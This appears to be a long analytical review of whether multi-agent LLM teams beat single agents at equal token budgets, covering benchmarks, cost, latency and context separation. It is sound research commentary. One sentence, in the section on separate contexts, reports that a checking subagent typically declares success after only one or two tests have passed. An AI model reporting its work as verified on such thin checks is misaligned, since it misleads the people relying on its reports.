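Gemini's visible thinking is a poor measure of how much the model thinks. With a 10,000-token cap on MuSiQue, the reported thinking token count for Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone averaged 1,687. Tran and Kiela could see only about 359 tokens of thinking text, so they describe the reported count as inflated by a factor of 4.7. Google's documentation gives a simpler explanation. The visible text is a summary, while the budget, token count and price apply to the model's full thoughts.

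This explanation changes how two of the findings should be read. First, the single agent's visible text stayed at about 350 tokens as the cap rose from 1,000 to 10,000, which suggested that the model was not thinking any further, but its reported token count rose from 637 to 1,687. Second, the sequential team produced 2.7 times as much visible text as the single agent at the largest cap, but their reported counts were almost identical, at 1,681 and 1,687. The comparison was therefore well matched on reported tokens, the more relevant measure, and the single agent scored higher, by 33.8% to 28.5%.

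At the smallest cap, 100 tokens, Flash's reported thinking on FRAMES was 89 tokens alone and 79 in debate, but the visible text came to about 200 and 850 tokens. Summarisation cannot explain this gap, because a summary should not be longer than what it summarises. It is therefore unclear how much thinking debate used to gain its 11-point lead.

### The data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as a team. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, including its reasoning so far, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The argument has three steps:

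1. The messages are a function of the full context, M = g(C), possibly with some randomness. Someone who already knows C therefore learns nothing more about Y from M.
2. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).
3. The lowest possible error rate is no higher with C than with M. Whatever rule a reader of M uses to guess the answer, a reader of C could first generate M from C and then use the same rule.

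For example, suppose there are four equally likely answers and the context determines which is right, but the message only narrows the choice to two. The context carries two bits of information about the answer and the message carries one. An ideal reader would always be right given the context, but only half the time given just the message.

The theorem holds, but it concerns an ideal reader with unlimited computation. Suppose the task is to find the prime factors of a 300-digit number. The number already determines its factors, so a message that lists them adds no information, but it would save a real model an enormous amount of computation. A chain of thought also adds no information in this sense, because the model generates it from the question and its own weights. It still raises accuracy, because real models are limited by computation as well as information.

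The theorem is also silent on how to divide a token budget. One chain of 10,000 tokens and ten chains of 1,000 are both functions of the question, and the inequality doesn't rank them. Nor does it apply if the agents have different sources, since a team could then pass on facts that never appeared in the single agent's context. What it does capture is the risk that a summary omits something the next agent needs. (The martingale result is a separate argument, about average belief during a debate.)

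### Damaging the single agent's reasoning

Tran and Kiela point out that the single agent could lose its advantage if it uses its context badly. They tested this with Qwen on MuSiQue at 1,000 thinking tokens. After the model wrote its reasoning, a program damaged the text by deleting words, masking them, replacing tokens with random ones or inserting irrelevant sentences. The model then answered from the damaged version. In the table, mild damage affects 30% of the text or adds 10 sentences, and heavy damage affects 70% or adds 30.

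| Damage | Single, mild (%) | Sequential, mild (%) | Single, heavy (%) | Sequential, heavy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 24.5 | 22.1 | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| Masking | 23.4 | 22.1 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| Random replacement | 24.3 | 21.7 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 25.7 | 22.8 | 25.6 | 23.3 |

Without damage, the single agent scored 26.0% and the sequential team 22.9%. The team scored higher only under heavy masking or heavy random replacement. The larger of its two leads, 2.5 points, is about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the scores as independent, so even this reversal is uncertain.

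Tran and Kiela suggest that a structured team copes better with damage because it filters and stabilises the reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the team gained little from its reasoning in the first place. With 100 thinking tokens, it scored 22.0%, less than a percentage point below its score with 1,000. The single agent scored 20.0% with 100 tokens, exactly its score after random tokens replaced 70% of its reasoning. Heavy damage may therefore just return both systems to the scores they get with almost no thinking.

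The experiment also differs from the practical problem that motivates it. People often divide work among agents because the source material is long or confusing, but the experiment left the question intact and damaged only the model's own reasoning. A better test would put the relevant facts in long, noisy documents and give the team and the single agent the same total budget.

### The missing vote

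None of the five teams uses self-consistency. The ensemble comes closest, but it gives the candidate answers to a judge instead of taking a vote. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) isolated this difference by drawing eight samples and either taking a vote or asking the model to choose the best one. For models below 7 billion parameters, choosing was less accurate than voting. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was about two points and no longer distinguishable from zero. The paper also found no method that beat repeated sampling with the same number of tokens in any of its four settings.

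The judge in Tran and Kiela's ensemble saw only final answers, and a judge may do better if it can read the reasoning. In *HeavySkill* (2026), a model read several parallel reasoning chains and deliberated before answering. This consistently beat a majority vote, and it could recover the right answer even when most of the chains were wrong. However, deliberation uses tokens that could instead generate more samples for a majority vote.

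The missing vote matters most at large budgets. At 10,000 tokens, the ensemble averaged 42.0% and the single agent 42.6%, so a slightly better way of combining the same answers could put the ensemble ahead. The single agent also had most of its budget left, enough to run more chains and take a vote. *ReasonLab* (2026) found similar underuse on multiple-choice questions, where models at a medium setting used only 7% to 20% of the thinking tokens they were allowed.

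### Several chains or one long one?

Other researchers have directly compared parallel chains with longer thinking, and their results conflict. Much of the disagreement comes from how they lengthen the thinking and whether each chain has enough tokens to finish.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) made models think for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time they were about to stop. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 82.2% to 87.3% as its thinking grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. When the 16,000 tokens were instead spent on parallel chains and a vote, accuracy was about ten points higher than with normal thinking. This is good evidence against forcing a model to continue, but weak evidence about models that have learned to use a long budget. *L1* (2025) trained models to control the length of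 their reasoning and found that voting was almost always worse than a longer chain at the same token budget.

Another way to use more tokens is to show the model its earlier answers and ask again. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* that models did worse this way than with the same number of independent attempts, although by the data-processing argument an ideal reader could only benefit from seeing the earlier answers. They tested Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems.

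Gu and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. Adding a vote to the sequential method did not close it. Longer context alone did not explain it either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the programming problems with no extra context and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code. The main problem seemed to be lack of exploration. Models that could see their earlier answers thought less and sometimes repeated an answer word for word. With detailed error reports, including results from hidden tests, the sequential method caught up for two of three models. However, the study matched the methods by number of answers, so the independent attempts probably used more thinking tokens.

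Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave five open models three, six or nine attempts, either independent or each building on earlier ones. Building on earlier attempts scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. On AIME 2025 with six attempts, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% when it built on earlier attempts and 30.0% when the attempts were independent.

The limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt may explain much of this. A model that reaches the limit on a hard problem can continue in its next attempt if it sees its earlier work, while an independent attempt starts again and may run out at the same point. The results fit this explanation, since building on earlier attempts led by about 19 points on average on the AIME problems but by less than five on GPQA Diamond's science questions, which may need shorter solutions. *Inference for Reasoning Models*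 (Verma, 2026) shows that such limits can strongly affect a score. Without thinking mode, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on GSM8K with a 256-token limit, which cut off 59% of its responses, and 92.0% with a 512-token limit, which cut off 3%.

Sharma and Chopra's figures are also inconsistent. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2024 with six attempts, the main results give 66.7% for the sequential method, but a later comparison of seven ways to combine those attempts gives at most 56.7%, the same as the score for independent attempts.

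The answer also depends on the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long sequences of simple steps, each dependent on the last. A vote over short answers from Gemma3 12B used as many tokens as one chain of thought but was much less reliable. Voting suits problems that a model can sometimes solve in one attempt, and helps less when nearly every attempt lacks a necessary intermediate step.

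Reasoning chains don't need to be long on problems that suit voting. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) started several chains at once, stopped when the first three had finished, and took a vote among them. At equal thinking compute, this beat an ordinary majority vote on mathematics. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) generated answers in parallel without a thinking stage and combined them with a simple selection rule. This beat a single answer with full thinking and took much less time.

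Stronger models have less to gain from extra samples on familiar benchmarks. In *Reevaluating Self-Consistency Scaling in Multi-Agent Systems*, Loo (2025) raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MATH-500 from 98% with one chain to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. If the test used 250 problems, as the scores suggest, the gain from one chain to fifteen is four problems. With twenty chains, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 0.4 on HotpotQA. Loo had another model read the chains and choose an answer instead of taking a vote, and did not test a single chain with the same total number of tokens.

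## Do larger agent societies and tool-using workflows pass controlled tests?

In controlled tests, agent teams do better than single agents on some tasks and much worse on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same tools on six benchmarks. The best kind of team scored 28 points higher than a single agent on financial research, but every kind of team scored at least 22 points lower on a planning game. Over all six benchmarks, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The teams also took more steps than the single agent, which may explain some of the gains.

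### Software companies and thousand-agent networks

Earlier claims for large teams relied on weaker comparisons. In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a simulated software company from copies of GPT-3.5. Agents with roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester work in pairs to design, code and test software. In each pair, one agent gives instructions and the other proposes solutions until they agree or reach ten rounds.

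Qian and colleagues compared ChatDev with GPT-Engineer and MetaGPT. GPT-Engineer is a single agent that writes the whole program in one step. MetaGPT, like ChatDev, assigns roles to several agents, but its agents follow procedures that human experts wrote in advance.

| System | Programs that run (%) | Quality score | Tokens per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 35.8 | 0.142 | 7,183 |
| MetaGPT | 41.5 | 0.152 | 29,279 |
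| ChatDev | 88.0 | 0.395 | 22,949 |

The quality score multiplies the share of programs without placeholder code, the share that run, and a measure of how closely the code resembles the request. None of these directly tests whether a program does what the user wanted. However, human judges preferred ChatDev's program to GPT-Engineer's in 90% of comparisons.

It is unclear whether teamwork caused ChatDev to score higher than GPT-Engineer, because ChatDev also used 3.2 times as many tokens and its agents could run and repair the code. A fairer baseline would let a single agent review, run and revise its own program with as many tokens as ChatDev used. Extra tokens and roles did not guarantee a large gain, since MetaGPT used four times as many tokens as GPT-Engineer and scored only slightly higher.

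When Qian and colleagues removed the role descriptions, ChatDev's quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.221, the largest drop in their tests of individual components. They take this as evidence for cooperation, but a role description is also an instruction. A programmer agent wrote graphical interfaces when its role description told it to prefer them and command-line programs when that description was removed, and a single agent could follow the same instruction.

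*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) extended the idea to networks of over a thousand agents, with each agent passing its work forward to the next. According to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, the tests included MMLU, HumanEval and ChatDev's software requests. As the network grew, performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Larger networks also make more calls, so the curve alone cannot show that collaboration caused the improvement.

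Later work found less benefit from size. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of identical agents working in sequence. Performance did not rise steadily with the number of agents, and they attribute the declines more to coordination overhead than to long contexts. Kim and colleagues varied team size from one to nine and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

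*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes estimating from a small pilot how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. A standard statistical formula shows why this number can have a limit. If the errors of every pair of agents have correlation ρ, then n agents provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten agents count as 1.8 and a thousand as just under two.

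### What tools change

An agent with tools acts on an environment, such as a set of files, a website or a game, and its mistakes can affect later steps. In PlanCraft, the planning game that Kim and colleagues used, an agent crafts items in Minecraft from a limited inventory, so an agent that uses up the wood can ruin another agent's plan. If each step of a 20-step task succeeds 95% of the time and no mistake can be undone, the whole task succeeds only 36% of the time.

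Handing work from one agent to another creates more chances for error. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a case where a multi-agent workflow lost one of the task's conditions while breaking the task into parts, and then answered without it.

Tools also make self-consistency harder to apply, because a vote cannot combine two different sequences of actions. An experimenter can instead run one agent several times in separate copies of the environment and keep the result that passes the most tests. But this requires good tests, and it doesn't work for actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email.

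Tools let agents in a team gather different information that is useful to share. For example, one agent can read a company's financial filings while another reads the news. A single agent could read both, given enough steps and a large enough context.

### Five ways to organise the agents

The first version of Kim and colleagues' study, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations: nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five architectures and four benchmarks. The 2026 revision added two programming benchmarks, bringing the total to 260. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

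- Independent: agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step combines their outputs.
- Centralized: an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and reviews what they return.
- Decentralized: three agents exchange and discuss their results over several rounds, as in a debate.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also communicate directly.

The table gives average success rates over the models, rounded to whole percentages.

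| Benchmark | Task | Single (%) | Independent (%) | Centralized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Workbench | Office work, such as email and calendars | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
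| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |

Kim and colleagues report relative changes, which look larger than the differences in points. The centralized team's 80.8% gain on Finance Agent is a rise of 28 points, and the independent team's 70.0% loss on PlanCraft is a fall of 40 points. The average relative change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

The differences on these two benchmarks are much larger than the noise. Finance Agent has 50 questions, and the gain would be about 2.9 standard errors even if it came from a single model. On PlanCraft, which has 100 tasks, the hybrid team had the smallest loss, at 22 points or 3.2 standard errors. The decentralized team's gains of about three points on Workbench and BrowseComp-Plus are much less certain. The two programming benchmarks have only 20 tasks each.

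Kim and colleagues attribute the Finance Agent result to the structure of the questions, which lets separate agents study revenue, costs and the market and then combine their findings. But the independent team gained about 20 of the 28 points even though its agents did not communicate. As with debate, most of the improvement came from having several agents work on the problem, and a smaller part came from what they told one another.

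### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, and maximum iterations, but their other figures do not fit this description.

| Architecture | Success rate (%) | Turns per task | Success per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 46.6 | 7.2 | 67.7 |
| Independent | 37.0 | 11.4 | 42.4 |
| Decentralized | 47.7 | 26.1 | 23.9 |
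| Centralized | 46.3 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 | 44.3 | 13.6 |

The single agent and the centralized team succeeded almost equally often, but the single agent's success per 1,000 tokens was 3.1 times as high, so the centralized team must have used about three times as many tokens. The iteration limits also differed. A single agent could take ten iterations, a decentralized team could take 27 (three agents, three rounds and three iterations per round), and a centralized team's three agents could take 45 over five rounds, not counting the orchestrator.

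The teams' losses on PlanCraft are more striking because most teams had more turns than the single agent. The unequal budgets also weaken the case for teams on Finance Agent. Its questions take a human expert 15 to 30 minutes, so ten iterations may not have been enough for one agent. A better baseline would give the single agent 45 iterations or several separate attempts.

Splitting a budget among agents can still handicap a team, even if its total budget is larger than a single agent's. The independent team averaged 11.4 turns, or about 3.8 for each of its three agents, while the single agent averaged 7.2. An agent that could finish a crafting task in seven turns may fail if stopped after four. In the centralized and decentralized teams, each agent had only three iterations per round before the next exchange.

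Kim and colleagues attribute the PlanCraft losses to fixed budgets that left each agent too little room to reason. That explanation is plausible for individual agents, but it means the result does not isolate the effect of working together. An experimenter could separate that effect from the effect of smaller budgets by letting every agent in the independent team use all ten iterations.

### A seventeenfold increase in errors?

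Kim and Liu (2026) write in Google's summary of the study, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, that independent agents "amplified errors by 17.2x", compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. A reader could easily take this to mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

The first version of the study defined error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1.9. Calculated from the average success rates, the ratio is 1.18 for the independent team and 1.01 for the centralized one.

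In the revision, Kim and colleagues explain that the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from analyzing the text agents produced while working, and they define a separate measure for failed tasks. The two figures may describe how mistakes spread inside a team, but they don't measure how much less reliable the team's final results are. In the revised statistical model, error amplification had no significant direct effect on success.

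### Ten benchmarks with shared tools

Fu and colleagues built the BenchAgent framework to compare a single agent with six multi-agent workflows. All seven used GPT-4.1 with the same tools, answer format, scoring and logging. The ten benchmarks covered mathematics, reading, programming, general reasoning and following instructions.

In the first version, from June 2026, Fu and colleagues ran each system once. Five of the six workflows scored below the single agent's average of 74.1%, by 2.56 to 11.29 points. The sixth, EvoAgent, which searches for better prompts for its agents, beat the single agent by 1.44 points. In an October revision, they averaged three runs and found the same pattern. EvoAgent scored 79.70% and the single agent 76.65%, while the other five workflows scored 1.71 to 8.76 points below the single agent.

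EvoAgent's lead in the June results came entirely from BBH, where it scored 94.0% and the single agent 78.3%. On the other nine benchmarks, the single agent averaged 73.7% and EvoAgent 73.5%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt search may have made the comparison unfair, because the single agent had no similar search.

The average can also exaggerate a team's deficit. Debate trailed by 2.56 points in June, but 2.0 of those came from getting six fewer problems right on AIME. That benchmark has only 30 problems and counts as much in the average as benchmarks with 400.

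BenchAgent limits the steps that each agent can take but sets no overall limit on tokens. In June, the single agent used about 27,400 tokens per task, and the workflows used between 8,500 and 105,800. Three of the five workflows that scored below the single agent used less than half as many tokens, which may partly explain their lower scores. Debate and ChatEval used more tokens than the single agent and still scored lower.

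BenchAgent's single-agent baseline was not especially strong. It scored 66.8% on MATH and the best multi-agent workflow scored 69.3%, while a simpler agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls scored 78.3% with the same model. The simpler agent was also better on BBH, at 85.0%, but worse on HumanEval.

### The Claude Code result

A team did much better in Fu and colleagues' other experiment, on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and many steps. In the June version, BenchAgent's single agent scored 37.6% and its best multi-agent workflow scored 46.7%. A team running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 66.7%. This team's workflow is "runtime-generated", meaning the system can create agents and assign their tasks and tools as it works. Fu and colleagues replaced Claude with GPT-4.1, so all the systems used the same model.

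Fu and colleagues treat Claude Code as a separate case study because they could not run it inside their framework without changing how it works. They used the same questions and similar types of tools, but Claude Code has its own tools, context management and stopping rules. They did not match the budgets. They also did not test Claude Code with only one agent, so they cannot tell whether its advantage came from the team or from the rest of the software.

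A scoring problem is unlikely to explain such a large lead. The June percentages suggest that the score left out nine questions, but counting all nine as wrong would lower it only to 63%. Higher token use is also an unlikely explanation, since the logs show about 53,000 tokens per question for Claude Code and 460,000 for BenchAgent's single agent. Fu and colleagues warn, however, that the logs may not be fully comparable.

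Giving a single agent a better model can produce a gain of the same size. BenchAgent's single agent scored 65.5% on GAIA when it used GLM-5 instead of GPT-4.1. With Qwen3-32B, all six of BenchAgent's multi-agent workflows scored below the single agent.

### Can task features predict a gain?

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb: adding agents brings little benefit, or does harm, once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

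0.040 − 0.236 × b,

where b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at b = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%.

This threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second number's p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance, when Kim and colleagues accounted for the fact that configurations tested on the same benchmark are not independent.

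They still call the ceiling their most robust finding, because the single agent's success rate remained a significant predictor in its own right. But this predictor shows only that systems tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well. The claim that extra agents help less on those tasks depends on the weaker result.

Some newer results point in the predicted direction. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% with its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. But on Terminal-Bench, the single agents averaged 34%, well below the supposed ceiling, and the centralized team scored lower.

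The evidence that teams do worse when a task involves many tools is weaker still, with a p-value that rose from 0.002 to 0.205 after the same correction. The sign of the effect is also puzzling, because the regression gives a negative coefficient to the number of tools multiplied by an efficiency score. The single agent has the highest efficiency score, so as the number of tools grows, this term lowers its predicted performance more than that of the teams. On Workbench, which has 16 tools, the centralized and decentralized teams scored about as well as the single agent.

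Whether a task divides into separate parts is a more convincing predictor, because it fits both the gain on Finance Agent and the losses on PlanCraft. But Kim and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the results, and it rests mainly on those two benchmarks. Their task complexity score does not capture the difference, since it is 0.407 for Finance Agent and 0.419 for PlanCraft. They also based that score partly on how badly teams performed, so it is not an independent predictor.

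The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A model with only three features (the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents) reaches an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The first version of the study, with four benchmarks, reported an R² of 0.513.

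Kim and colleagues also report that their predictive model picks the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, but these come from the same benchmarks as the configurations used to fit it. When they applied it to GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini 3 models, it incorrectly predicted that the hybrid team would be best for each of the three.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a workflow helps when it suits the kind of mistake a task tends to produce. In their June results, ChatEval, which uses several judges, scored 84.3% on a test of following explicit instructions, compared with 62.8% for the single agent. That gain is far larger than noise would explain, although ChatEval used almost four times as many tokens on average. But on AIME, ChatEval solved one of the 30 problems, while the single agent solved 14.

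## What do today's agent teams buy, and at what price?

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer built-in agent teams with a leader. In an October 2026 comparison, these teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents and scored clearly higher in one case out of four. Some teams also finished sooner, an advantage that tests at equal token budgets don't measure.

### Fifty web applications

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the model-benchmarking company Vals AI, compares single agents with agent teams. OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each built the same 50 web applications from written specifications. Each model worked alone and as a team, at medium and at maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. In a team, a lead agent could run up to five subagents at once, and its instructions were to split the work into independent parts, delegate them,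 and then integrate and check the result. Browser agents tested each finished application by clicking through it, and the score is the average share of tests an application passed.

| Model and effort | Score: single → team (%) | Difference (95% interval) | Cost per app: single → team | Median time: single → team (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6 → 84.9 | +7.3 (2.3 to 12.4) | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
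| Sol, maximum | 89.0 → 90.4 | +1.4 (−1.7 to 4.5) | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5 → 91.2 | −0.3 (−3.2 to 2.5) | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8 → 93.2 | +3.4 (−1.4 to 8.3) | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant, with p = 0.005 in a paired comparison over the 50 applications. It remains significant after multiplying the p-value by four to correct for the four comparisons (p = 0.02). The intervals for the other three differences all include zero, but the last is wide enough that it does not rule out a gain as large as Sol's.

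Each setup built each application once. The paired test allows for luck in individual builds, because that luck adds to the spread of the differences. More builds would narrow the intervals, and would help most with the expensive Opus team, where the result is least certain.

### What else the money could buy

Sol's medium-effort team clearly outperforms the same model working alone at medium effort, but costs two and a half times as much. At maximum effort, Sol alone scored 89.0% for $4.82, compared with the team's 84.9% for $3.07. The single agent scored four points higher but cost 1.6 times as much.

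A single agent at an effort level between medium and maximum would match the team's price more closely, but Vals AI didn't test one. A straight line between Sol's two single-agent results passes through 83.5% at $3.07, 1.4 points below the team. Extra spending usually brings diminishing returns, so the real curve probably lies above that line, and a single agent might well equal the team for the same money. Intermediate effort levels are common. For example, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* lists two between medium and maximum for that model and describes effort as the main way to balance intelligence, speed and cost.

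Changing the model is even better value. Opus alone at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08. It beat four of the other seven setups, two of them teams, on both score and cost. Only the Opus team scored higher, but it cost $122, 30 times as much, and its 1.7-point lead is within the noise.

The study also did not price a repeated-sampling baseline. The cost of Sol's medium-effort team would cover two runs of the medium-effort single agent, with 63 cents left for an agent to test both applications and pick one. The cost of the $122 team would cover 29 runs of Opus alone at medium effort. The testing agent would have to choose without seeing the benchmark's own tests.

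### Why teams read so much

Most of the teams' extra cost is cached input. An agent with tools calls the model again after every action, and each call includes everything in its context so far. Amplifying, a site that tracks model prices, lists cached input for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 10 cents per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal rate, but the teams read a lot of it. In the maximum-effort Opus teams, the subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application and the lead 17 million, while the single agent read 55 million. Even at Sonnet's price, the subagents' 224 million tokens would cost $22.

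Dividing a task among agents can reduce or increase the number of tokens read, depending on how many calls each agent makes. Suppose a specification has 20,000 tokens, every call adds 1,000 tokens to the context, and one agent finishes the job in 100 calls. Because it rereads its context on every call, it reads 2 million tokens of specification and about 5 million tokens of accumulated work, or 7 million in all. If four subagents make 25 calls each, they also read the specification 100 times, but their contexts stay shorter, so the total falls to 3.2 million. If each subagent needs 100 calls, the total is 28 million, four times what the single agent read.

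The Opus teams look more like the last case. Their subagents must have made many more calls than the single agent, or included far more text in each call. Some of this extra work was checking, since the lead Opus agent assigned subagents to test as well as build.

### When a team is faster

An equal-token test ignores how long an answer takes, but a user may gladly pay twice as much to get it in half the time. It is hard to speed up a single agent by spending more, but several agents can write in parallel.

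The possible saving depends on how much of the work they can share. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, and n agents divide the rest evenly, the job takes

s + (1 − s)/n

of the original time. This relationship is known as Amdahl's law. If planning, integration and final testing take up 40% of a 38-minute job, five subagents can cut it to 20 minutes at best. The formula assumes that dividing the work creates no additional work, which the costs above show to be optimistic.

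Sol's teams saved time at both effort levels, about 11 minutes at maximum effort and half a minute at medium. Opus's teams took longer, by six minutes at medium effort and more than an hour and a half at maximum. Vals AI attributed the difference to how the leads organised the work. Sol's lead usually divided the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead first wrote a contract describing how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves, each of which had to wait for the previous one to finish.

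Anthropic warns in its guide to building multi-agent systems that agent teams often take longer overall than single agents because they do so much more computation. It says the main benefit of working in parallel is thoroughness, because several agents can search more material than fits in one context. It also advises letting the lead agent keep working while its subagents run, which removes one source of delay.

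A deadline changes the fair baseline. Someone who needs an application within 15 minutes could use Sol's medium-effort team but not its maximum-effort single agent. They could also run several independent Sol agents in parallel and keep the best result, which would take little more time than running one. A team is worth using under a deadline if it beats that alternative, but nobody tested this here.

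### The research system and its token bill

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes the team behind Claude's research feature, reports a much larger gain. Claude Opus 4 led subagents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and the team outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test of research questions. One question required finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the work among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Willison, who had been sceptical of multi-agent systems, wrote in June 2025 that the post had changed his mind.

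The 90.2% is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. The team also had a much larger token budget. *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work*, a commentary on the post, cites Anthropic's estimate that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. A single agent uses about four times as many as a chat, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent, not 15 times. This is consistent with the range of three to ten times in Anthropic's later guide.

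At those rates, one team run uses as many tokens as almost four single-agent runs. A fair test would run the single agent that many times and have it merge the reports. It might still fail on the board-member question if every run got stuck at the same point, but it might succeed if told to work through the list in four separate sections.

Anthropic itself attributes most of the benefit to token use. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%, which leaves only 5% for the number of agents to explain. The analysis was not a controlled experiment, however, and a run that is going well may also continue for longer and so use more tokens. The 90.2% gain also came from a different test. On the related BrowseComp-Plus, Kim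 and colleagues found that a single agent and a team with a leader did equally well.

A reasonable defence of the research system is that a single agent may be unable to use four times as many tokens well, because it fills its context or stops too early. A team is then a practical way to use them. This claim is about particular models in 2025, and it can be tested on newer ones by giving them a higher effort setting, as Vals AI did.

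### Separate contexts

Separating contexts can be worthwhile even when a single agent has enough tokens. Anthropic's guide describes a customer-support agent that must look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens to its context, most of them irrelevant to the fault. A subagent can read the history and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. If the main agent then makes 20 more calls, it rereads at most 2,000 tokens of summary instead of 40,000 tokens of history, and there is less irrelevant text to distract it.

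The guide recommends starting with one agent and adding others only to protect a context, to work in parallel or to specialise. It also advises against dividing software work by job title, which is how the simulated software companies of 2023 divided it. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work, because each handover lost some of the reasons behind earlier decisions. Anthropic therefore suggests combining these jobs in one agent, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests.

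The exception is a subagent that only checks finished work, since it can run the tests without knowing how the program was written. It typically fails by declaring success after only one or two tests have been run and passed. According to the guide, stronger lead models can increasingly do this checking themselves, so even this subagent may become unnecessary.

Splitting information among agents leads to worse decisions when the parts need to be considered together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measured this effect with a task that psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. Suppose all four know the same three facts in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different fact in favour of candidate B. Each agent alone prefers A, because it knows three facts for A and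 only one for B. The agents can see that B leads by four to three only if they pool what they know.

Groups running on Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model in the test, chose the right option in about 85% of cases. Groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%, worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts favored the wrong option. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. With 400 discussions per model, gaps this large cannot be due to chance.

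The experiment measures how much is lost when agents have to pass on facts that one agent could have read directly. It does not compare two ways of using a compute budget, because the single agent had more information than any member of the group. If all the facts fit in one context, dividing them among agents is a poor choice for most of these models. When separate companies or people hold the facts, no single agent can see everything, so the useful comparison is between different ways of running the group.

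### Agents that share discoveries

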